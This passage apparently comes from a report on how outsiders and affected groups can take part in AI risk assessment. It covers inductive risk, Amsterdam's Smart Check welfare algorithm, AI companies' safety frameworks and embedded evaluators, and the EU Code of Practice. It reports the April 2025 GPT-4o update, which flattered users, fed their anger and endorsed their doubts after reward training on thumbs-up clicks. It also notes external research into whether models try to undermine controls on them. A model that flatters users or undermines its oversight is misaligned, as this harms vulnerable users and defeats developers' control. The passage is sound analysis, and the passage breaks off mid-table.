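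Both methods can make modellers consider harms that arrive late, but neither reveals what future people will want, because those who speak for them can only guess. Modellers can safely assume a few things, such as that future people will not want to catch a deadly disease, and be more cautious about contested questions, such as how much they will value privacy. Uncertainty about future people's preferences is also a reason to avoid irreversible harms.

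### When everyone is a possible victim

A deliberate epidemic could kill almost anyone, but some people would be more exposed than others and may have special knowledge of the risk. A care-home worker knows how often staff come in sick because they can't afford to stay at home. Someone with a weakened immune system knows which precautions fail when other people stop taking them. Most people have never seen a biological attack and can't judge whether a chatbot would make one easier. But these facts concern the later stages of the scenario, which people can discuss without learning how an attack would work.

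Exposure also differs between countries. Ireri and colleagues distinguish a hazard (the source of danger) from the weaknesses that let it do damage and from people's exposure to it. They point out that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and that the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, compared with the 4.45 needed for universal health coverage. Modellers who assumed well-staffed hospitals and working refrigerators would badly underestimate the deaths there.

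Ireri and colleagues draw a warning from the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria in the 1950s and 1960s. The campaign used much the same strategy around the world and succeeded in many regions, but failed in Africa, where public health systems were weaker and many more people were exposed. The disease was the same, so more expertise in malaria alone would not have solved the problem. Ireri and colleagues are researchers, many of them based in Africa, and their argument is not based on a public consultation. A nurse in a rural clinic could probably add details they don't have.

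The argument about entitlement applies even more clearly here, because everyone would bear some of the risk. Citizens' juries could consider how much risk of an epidemic is acceptable in return for a more helpful chatbot, using experts' estimates of both. Jurors would need help with the numbers. James Hammitt and John Graham (1999) reviewed surveys that asked what people would pay to reduce small risks to their health, and found that the amounts rose far less than they should have for larger reductions. Jurors may therefore react similarly to yearly risks of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, although the first means ten times as many expected deaths.

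Organisers could describe both risks as expected deaths in a country the size of the juror's own, and see whether the answers change. They could also ask jurors to compare policies instead of naming an acceptable probability, such as a chatbot that answers every biology question and one that asks users to prove they work in a laboratory before it answers the most dangerous ones. Jurors could say how much inconvenience they would accept for a given reduction in risk, and who should bear it. A jury from one country could speak only for that country, but the disease would cross borders, so developers would need juries in several countries, including poor ones with weak hospitals, and a way to decide what to do if the juries disagreed.

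## When experts and affected groups disagree

Modellers who consult both experts and affected groups may get incompatible answers. A virologist may think a chatbot is safe to release while the public wants it held back, or a statistician may find a hiring tool fair while applicants want it withdrawn. A common rule is that experts settle the facts and the public settles the values. This stops a company from putting questions about laboratory technique to a vote, and virologists from deciding what everyone else must accept. But it assumes that experts can settle the facts without making value judgements, and some philosophers have long argued that they can't.

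### How much evidence is enough

Richard Rudner (1953) pointed out in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists who accept one have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The philosopher Carl Hempel called the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk", as Henschen notes in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*.

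Suppose a company has to decide whether its chatbot needs extra safeguards against biological misuse. If it adds them to a harmless chatbot, it has raised a false alarm, and students lose answers they could safely have had. If it leaves them off a dangerous one, it has missed a threat. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed threat and p the probability that the chatbot is dangerous. Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when

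p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

If a missed threat is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should add safeguards whenever the probability that the threat is real is above about 1%. If it is only ten times as bad, the cut-off is about 9%. Two people who agree on the virology and put the probability at 5% can therefore disagree about the safeguards because they disagree about how much worse a missed threat would be.

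The same ratio determines how much testing is enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for how much testers learn from a clean result, in which the model gives no harmful answers. Suppose a dangerous chatbot would answer 1% of the test questions harmfully and an acceptable one 0.5%, and the company initially thinks its chatbot is equally likely to be either. The table applies the formula to three views of the costs.

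| A missed threat is as bad as | Add safeguards if the probability of danger is above | Clean answers needed to do without them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 false alarms | 33% | 138 |
| 10 false alarms | 9% | 458 |
| 100 false alarms | 1% | 915 |

A tester who stops after 500 clean answers and calls the chatbot acceptable has taken a position on the ratio, perhaps without realising it. Rarer harms need far more testing. If a dangerous chatbot gave only one harmful answer in 100,000, the bottom row would require about 920,000 clean answers. Kaur gives 100,000 answers as an example of the most a company could feasibly collect, and argues that beyond such a limit developers need another kind of evidence.

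Statistical conventions can hide the same judgement. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, though Rudner quotes a textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about such levels. The laboratory trial with 153 novices kept the chance of a false alarm at about 5%, but so few of them finished that it was more likely than not to miss a doubling in the odds of success. Anyone who thinks missing a threat is worse than a false alarm would want the chance of a miss to be the lower of the two.

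### Whether experts can simply report probabilities

Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all, but should supply probabilities and let other people decide what to do. The same hypothesis may matter to several decisions with different stakes. In Jeffrey's example, a doctor about to vaccinate a child needs to be surer that the vaccine contains no live virus than a vet about to vaccinate a monkey. Jackson and colleagues say something similar about risk models. A company checking whether it has crossed a threshold may need cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while rougher figures may do for choosing between safeguards.

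Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so has still judged the evidence to be good enough. His argument isn't fully convincing, because the scientist could report a wide range and explain how uncertain that range is.

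The philosopher Heather Douglas went further in 2000, arguing that scientists face these choices long before they have a probability to report. Douglas's main example was dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Different groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting doubtful cases as tumours makes a false alarm more likely, while leaving them out makes it more likely that a real danger is missed. *Inductive Risk* quotes Douglas's later advice that scientists should consider the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly". People who test chatbots face the same problem with vague answers. Kaur points out that a stricter judge, who counts borderline answers as harmful, will measure a higher rate of harm from the same model.

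In *Inductive risk*, Dressel separates the claim that scientists can avoid such value judgements from the claim that they should. Even if virologists can't avoid them entirely, they can make few of them and disclose the ones they make. The rule about facts and values is therefore still useful as a rough division of labour. But experts need to know how the public weighs the two errors before they decide how to count borderline cases, and they need to tell the public how they counted them.

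### Alternating analysis and deliberation

The US National Research Council, which advised the American government on science, recommended a process of this kind in *Understanding Risk* (1996). The report distinguished analysis, in which specialists use systematic methods to answer factual questions, from deliberation, in which officials, scientists and "interested and affected parties" discuss what matters and what to do. The process alternates between the two. The participants discuss which questions need answers, the specialists work on them, and the participants may then change the questions based on what they have learned.

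At the first meeting about the hiring tool, applicants might say that they most dislike being rejected without anyone reading what they wrote. A statistician could then count how many experienced applicants fall below the top hundred, which is 400 of the 500 in the earlier example. After hearing this, the group might stop discussing how to improve the ranking and ask whether recruiters could read a random sample of the rejected applications. The statistician would then work out how large a sample is needed to reveal a serious problem. A single consultation at the end would probably have produced only a complaint about the ranking.

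The Council did not promise agreement, and an official or a company still has to decide. It also accepted that a full process would be too much for routine decisions. AI companies release models so often that they could hardly repeat the process for each one, though they could use it to set severity scales and thresholds, which change less often. People with free time and professional advisers have an advantage in long discussions. In 2008, the Council reviewed the evidence on environmental decisions and concluded that participation can improve decisions and make them more legitimate if officials run it well, but can reduce trust if they run it badly.

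The organisers can also decide beforehand whether anyone should build the system, as happened in Amsterdam. Bias bounties share this weakness.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers already did this by hand, but more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more faulty applications. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents from facing debt collection. It also wanted to avoid a repeat of the scandal in which the national government used an algorithm and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents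 of childcare-benefit fraud.

The designers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the model. But it learned from 3,400 past investigations, and Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city says it consulted, warns that such data can carry old biases into a new system.

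The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and people who represented them, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022, after two more meetings, they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. They added that the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They then stopped taking part, and the city continued the experiment without them.

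The city also had to choose a definition of fairness. It wanted every group to bear the same burden of mistaken investigations, so it compared the percentage of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so by the city's definition it was unfair to the non-Dutch. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, so by that measure it was unfair to the Dutch. If groups differ in the share of applications that need investigating, reducing one of these gaps tends to widen another, and nobody can tell from the statistics which gap matters more.

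When the city tested the model on recent applications in May 2022, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women. To correct the model, analysts gave less weight in training to past non-Western applicants who had warranted investigation and more to those who hadn't. This nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western nationals but widened the gap between parents and other people. The city then told the public, in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, that the model was fairer than caseworkers on almost all sensitive characteristics and better at spotting applications that needed investigation.

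The pilot, in spring and summer 2023, showed otherwise. The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, which flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at choosing whom to flag. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have fixed the overflagging by raising the score at which the model flagged someone, but finds it harder to explain why the bias reversed.

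Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased.

### Accuracy and whether the system should exist

Some of the objections to Smart Check, including Ghebreab's point about old biases, were about accuracy. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also warned that correcting the bias against migrants in general might leave a bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. The tests partly confirmed these objections, which better data could in principle answer.

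Other objections would have applied even to a perfect model. De Zwart questioned whether a city may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. The Participation Council thought the experiment itself affected people's rights. Experts have not settled such questions either. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, finds it hard to say whether governments should use algorithms at all to detect fraud.

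The complaint about proportion combined a factual claim with a value judgment. If 1,000 people apply and 3% commit fraud, the city has to screen 970 honest people to find 30 dishonest ones. If it investigates 70 applicants, at least 40 of them have committed no fraud, though some may have made mistakes. Analysts can check those numbers, but they can't determine how many honest people it is right to investigate for each fraud found.

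Smart Check flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. The scores weren't accurate probabilities, because more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. If they had been accurate, the formula for the chatbot would apply, and 0.56 would imply that a needless investigation is about 1.3 times as bad as missing a faulty application. A welfare recipient who thought it nine times as bad would then have wanted a cut-off of 0.9. Even with inaccurate scores, the cut-off was a technical setting that expressed a value judgement, and the city could have discussed it with the Participation Council.

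De Koning thought the Council would never have approved because there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may have been right that no test result would have satisfied everyone, but that doesn't show its members were unreasonable, since some of their objections were not about test results. The case for continuing the pilot also had some merit. Council member Anke van der Vliet said the Council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too, so stopping the pilot left people exposed to a different bias.

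Groot Wassink told Amsterdam's elected city council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". That reason addresses only the objections about accuracy. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member who had learned of the project only in the month the city planned to start the pilot, worried that the city still hadn't decided what kind of profiling was justified. A city welfare adviser has said that the city won't use AI for this again, but also that it was perhaps "not yet" the time to do so, which suggests that the argument could reopen if the city had a better model.

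### Who gets the final say

The Participation Council had no power to stop the pilot. The ordinance that governed the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), let members advise on welfare policy and required the city's executive to explicitly consider their advice. It gave them no veto, and it didn't require the executive to explain why it rejected advice.

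The choice of decision rule matters most to a small group that faces a severe harm. Suppose a hiring tool gets faster answers for 980 of 1,000 applicants but shuts the other 20 out of work because illness interrupted their careers. If the 20 can only advise, they may get the tool improved, as the Participation Council did, but the employer can still use it even if they object. The employer may also control who gives the advice. Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 after an evaluation found that the system wasn't working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). That document doesn't mention Smart Check. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the replacement council can also only advise. The same regulation has the executive appoint the members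 and bars anyone who left the old council from joining. The city presents that exclusion as part of its limit on how long members may serve.

A duty to give reasons would force the employer to write down why faster answers for 980 people justify shutting out 20. The 20 could show that explanation to a court or a journalist, and an employer with no good reason might back down. But a shameless employer could give a bad reason and carry on. The duty also works poorly if nobody publishes the advice. Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, on the openresearch.amsterdam site, tells staff to explain their choices honestly and clearly. The same site says the Participation Council gave "valuable input" on Smart Check but omits the council's request to stop it.

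In an equal vote, the 20 lose by 980 to 20. Weighting votes by people's stakes, an idea related to the all-affected principle, could protect them. If each of the 20 had 50 votes, they would win by 1,000 to 980. With 40 votes each, they would lose by 980 to 800. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides the result, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate their own stake.

A veto would let the 20 block the tool whatever the weights. But a veto also protects the existing arrangement, which may be hurting somebody else. If the Participation Council had vetoed Smart Check, women would still have faced caseworkers who were more likely to flag them wrongly. A company also couldn't give a veto to everyone an epidemic might kill, because one refusal would block a chatbot that helped millions of people.

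A temporary veto is a reasonable compromise when a harm is severe, hard to reverse and concentrated on a few people. The affected group could halt the system until an independent body had heard both sides. German law gives employees a similar power. A works council, which represents a firm's staff, must approve technology that can monitor them before the employer introduces it, and a conciliation board settles any disagreement. For less severe harms, published advice and a duty to answer it would usually be enough.

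### What modellers have to keep secret

People can use these powers well only if they know what they are deciding about. Most of what applicants need to know about a hiring tool is safe to disclose, and Amsterdam disclosed Smart Check's 15 inputs. But a detailed scenario for a biological attack could show an attacker which steps matter. Even the estimated chance of failure at each stage could show where to concentrate effort.

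Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. A company could tell everyone which harms it considered, where it set its thresholds, whom it consulted and roughly how large it thinks the overall risk is. Outsiders who had passed background checks, some of them chosen by civil society groups, could also see the scenarios and the estimates for each step. Only a few specialists with security clearance would see the technical questions and the model's answers.

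The public can debate values without seeing the restricted material. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) identifies three trade-offs in deciding how much risk is acceptable: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of reducing a risk should count, and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these. The public can also debate the severity scale. For example, experts could tell a citizens' jury that they think there is a 5% chance that a chatbot is dangerous. The jury could then discuss how many needless refusals of students' questions would be as bad as missing one dangerous model.

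But secrecy also protects modellers from criticism. A company that decides for itself what is too dangerous to publish may be tempted to withhold what is merely embarrassing, and critics can't point out a missing step in a scenario they have never seen. Inductive risk makes this worse, because a jury that sees only the figure of 5% doesn't know whether the testers counted borderline answers as harmful. The company could safely publish how the testers classified those answers. It could also have an independent body decide what to withhold and review each restriction after a fixed time.

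Outsiders can sometimes check material they aren't allowed to see. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists the records of individual applicants, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests for the city to run and received only the totals. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, they found that Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not looked for. Independent biologists could test a chatbot in a similar way by choosing the questions and publishing only the scores.

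## What AI companies ask outsiders and what they do with the answers

AI companies consult many outsiders, but mostly to find out whether an AI model can do something dangerous that the company has already described. For example, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol on virology questions before its release. The scores measured how well the model answered, not whether OpenAI had missed a scenario. Outsiders can also help write a threat model, for instance by telling the company which laboratory task beginners fail at, or check the reasoning in a finished one. A company may have dozens of outside testers without any outsider having reviewed its threat model.

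### Whom the companies ask, and when

Anthropic's own specialists write its threat models. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. The specialists draft each report, colleagues criticise it, and Anthropic says it will "usually" also ask trusted outsiders for feedback. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether the assessment is good enough.

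Anthropic also has detailed rules for outside review. Reviewers receive a nearly complete copy of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may criticise it freely as long as they don't publish confidential information. But Anthropic has to arrange a review only if a report both covers a model that could automate AI research and omits so much that readers can't judge the risk for themselves. A report on a chatbot that could help a beginner misuse biology, but could not automate AI research, would not require a review.

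The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, can also demand a review. Anthropic gave it this power in April (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers need experience testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. They don't need to know virology, although Anthropic may divide a report among reviewers with different specialities.

OpenAI leaves more to its own discretion. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, OpenAI says it takes feedback on possible risks from academics, domain experts, industry bodies and governments "where appropriate". It "may" also ask experts and "other stakeholders", whom it doesn't identify, to help assess a risk or judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. Outside experts can advise the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's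 older voluntary policy, senior management can reject the group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee, so outside experts may have to persuade both the group and senior management. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the older policy, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

OpenAI makes firmer promises about testing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, before releasing Astra, the company said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI had also announced a "Frontier Risk Council" of experienced cyber defenders to advise its teams.

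For the other four companies, the table relies on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study whose assessments predate Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite. The study covers only what companies promise in their frameworks. The companies may consult more people than they promise to, and may have changed their promises since.

| Company | Helping to write the threat model | Testing the AI model | Reviewing the threat model |
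|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff write it, and outsiders usually comment | Outside evaluations "as appropriate", and rewards for people who defeat its safeguards | Public review, compulsory only for some reports |
| OpenAI | Feedback from experts and governments "where appropriate" | Governments and safety organisations on cyberattacks, and four embedded organisations on alignment | Experts may advise, but no compulsory review |
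| Google DeepMind | Draws on research and industry forums when setting thresholds | Optional outside advice on safeguards | No commitment to an outside audit |
| Meta | Workshops, with outside experts "where relevant" | No firm commitment | No commitment to an outside audit |
| Microsoft | None reported | No firm commitment | Internal audit only |
| xAI | None reported | No firm commitment | States what access reviewers would get, but promises no audit |

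### How the frameworks scored

The SaferAI researchers scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% if the framework covers it moderately well and 100% if the coverage could hardly be better. Phrases such as "we may consider" lower the score, because a company can write them and then do nothing.

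| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

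The six companies differ most in their safeguards and in who is responsible for decisions. Anthropic scored higher for having a named executive in charge, a trust outside the board and a way for staff to report breaches anonymously. OpenAI scored higher for its advisory group and a board committee that can reverse management's decisions. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind because it described concrete threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind used more phrases like "if deemed necessary". xAI published a five-step path to a biological attack, the most detailed threat model in any of the frameworks, but said almost nothing specific about its safeguards. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

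One criterion was whether outsiders check the company's risk models. Only Anthropic stood out, and only because it expected auditors of its computer security to validate the threat models they dealt with. It promised no such check for its main risks, such as biological weapons.

All 12 companies scored 10% or less on feeding testers' findings back into their risk models. If a tester notices that a chatbot is unusually good at keeping discouraged beginners going, for example, the company might block the answers the tester saw without adding a scenario to its risk model in which persistence matters more than knowledge. The companies also scored close to zero on asking outside experts or the public how much risk to accept, a decision in which the public has the strongest claim to a say under the all-affected principle.

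The scores measure documents, so a company that does little but writes about it well could outscore a more careful company that publishes less. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. Rankings depend on what the raters count. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

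### Outsiders inside OpenAI

All 12 companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic and OpenAI have since taken steps towards this. Anthropic's reviewers can now publish their criticisms, though *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, notes that the company's new reports still rely largely on self-reporting. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work with the company's internal systems.

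The four organisations' work mostly concerns alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models as they train, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This goes further than ordinary testing because Transluce can point out where OpenAI has no test. But OpenAI has not asked any of the four to check its biological scenarios.

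Zvi Mowshowitz describes the terms of OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

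### Orphan risks

Outsiders can only test or review the risks a company has put on its list. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human website, 2026), Andrew Maynard examines how risks get onto that list and come off it by comparing documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published since 2023. Maynard found that companies keep different lists for themselves and for regulators.

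OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is the main example. In December 2023 the company made it one of four risks in its first Preparedness Framework, with its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit a revised framework meant only for the gravest harms, such as thousands of deaths. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. In May 2026 much the same risk reappeared as "harmful manipulation" in the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between. The difference was that the law now influenced which risks OpenAI listed.

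Maynard calls a risk that loses its place in this way an "orphan risk", and the gap between a company's list and the regulators' list the "safety differential". A company's own framework selects risks using four filters: whether the company can measure the risk, whether it is severe enough, whether anyone can audit it, and how much of a competitive disadvantage managing it would create. A discriminatory hiring tool passes two of these fairly easily, since an engineer can measure the gap in pass rates and an auditor can check it. It fails on severity because a single rejection is far less harmful than thousands of deaths.

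The law did not fully restore scrutiny of persuasion either. In its regulatory framework, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks but not of manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It thinks monitoring after release will work better than testing beforehand. That may well be right for influence operations, which involve many accounts over several weeks, but it leaves outsiders without a threshold to check. Google DeepMind, by contrast, included manipulation in its own framework.

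The two kinds of document also have much in common. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found relevant passages in the published documents of at least five companies for most of the safety measures in a draft of the EU's Code of Practice. So the difference may be more in which risks the companies choose than in how they say they will manage them.

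Companies have a good reason for keeping their frameworks narrow. Anthropic says it wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage policy and its research on social impacts deal with other concerns. A company can't undo an epidemic the way it can withdraw a biased hiring tool and compensate the applicants. If it had to prepare the same tests, thresholds and plans to halt development for 40 risks, it would probably do all of them badly, and its staff might spend as much time on minor problems, such as rude answers, as on biological weapons.

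That is a sound argument for a short list, but it depends on other teams dealing with everything else. Maynard replies that outsiders can't tell whether they do, because those teams publish no thresholds, don't commit in advance to any response and leave no dated public record of how their thinking has changed. In the same month that OpenAI dropped persuasion, one of its updates tested how well the other teams' arrangements worked.

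### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which was particularly dangerous for people in a mental-health crisis. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an explanation in early May.

Developers train a model partly by rewarding the answers they prefer. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People tend to like being agreed with, and OpenAI concluded that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the existing reward that limited flattery.

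Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each new version by talking to it, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, in which a person comes to depend on a chatbot for support, but that work was not part of the process either. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

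OpenAI had some reason to discount the testers' warning. Testers probably complain about the tone of many updates that turn out to be harmless, and these testers hadn't named a danger. But the favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. The user trial and the reward that had caused the problem both measured whether people liked the model's answers, so a flattering model would be expected to do well on both. Liking an answer was a proxy for being helped by it, much as medical spending was a proxy for illness, and the testers' unease was one of the few signs that did not depend on that proxy. OpenAI could also have waited a week with little harm to itself, asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, and shown those to a psychiatrist, who might have recognised the danger of a chatbot that agrees with a delusion.

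The testers were OpenAI's own staff, so the case doesn't show that the company ignored outsiders. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* reports that before OpenAI first launched GPT-4o in 2024, it had worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. Even a large and varied group of testers can't settle what a company should do when one of them has a concern but no measurement to support it.

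After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and be prepared to block a release over a model's behaviour, even if its metrics looked good. It then consulted more widely, and by October 2025 more than 170 clinicians had helped it write ideal answers for conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance, and had rated its models' answers. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million people out of 800 million. In the same month, OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose eight members advise the company but do not make its decisions.

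OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. This probably matters more than the council, because managers now see a poor result with the other test results when they decide on a release, and no longer have to weigh a tester's feeling against good scores. The case partly supports the companies' defence of narrow frameworks, because another team did deal with a risk that would not kill thousands of people in one incident, but it did so only after the update had reached the public.

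Clinicians who rated the same answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so a model could pass the new test with some raters and fail it with others. Users also may not share the clinicians' view of what is good for them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many people who had grown attached to it protested, and the company brought it back for paying customers. Those users could have told a threat modeller what they got from the chatbot and what losing it was like, which clinicians would know only secondhand.

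A test for emotional reliance also won't help the next tester who notices something that nobody has measured. OpenAI has promised to take such warnings seriously, but managers under pressure to release still decide how seriously to take each one. A firmer rule would let any expert tester delay an update for a few days by submitting the conversations that worried them. Someone outside the product team would then have to answer the concern in writing or turn it into a test. Most of these delays would probably be unnecessary, but waiting a few days is worthwhile when an update reaches hundreds of millions of people.

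## Who writes the official list of harms

OpenAI began listing manipulation as a risk again in 2026 in response to a list that outsiders had helped to write. The list is part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which went through three public drafts before the final version of July 2025, so anyone can see which harms were added or removed. Discrimination was on the compulsory list in the first two drafts. The drafters removed it in the third, and civil society groups and some of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected.

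### Thirteen drafters and nearly 1,000 participants

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Office looked for expertise, independence (including having no financial interests), and diversity of gender and geography. Nine of the 13 wrote the chapter on safety and security.

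Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting online in September 2024. The European Commission (2024) says they included AI developers, businesses that build on the developers' models, academics and civil society groups. An initial consultation brought in 427 submissions, and the chairs received 354 more on the first draft and 336 on the second. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), they also held working-group meetings where participants could ask questions and answer polls. The chairs published the second draft only five weeks after the first, so they had little time to consider the comments on the first.

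Participants could comment, but the chairs decided what to write, which is consultation rather than partnership on Arnstein's ladder. Developers had more opportunities to speak than anyone else. The European Commission called them the "main addressees" of the Code, invited them to separate workshops in every drafting round, and provided minutes to the other participants. When the third draft came out, the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that use the models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

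Listening closely to developers made practical sense because signing the Code is voluntary, and a strict version that nobody signed would have achieved little. But voluntary signing also gave developers bargaining power that a rejected job applicant did not have.

The chairs explained many of their changes, leaving a clearer record of what participants changed than most consultations do. Participants had said that 12 months was too short a time to keep records of serious incidents, so the chairs tripled it in the third draft. Others doubted that there were enough qualified outside evaluators, so the chairs gave companies until November 2025 to start using them.

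### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The table follows the harms through the four versions.

| Version | Risks every signatory had to assess | Discrimination | Child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
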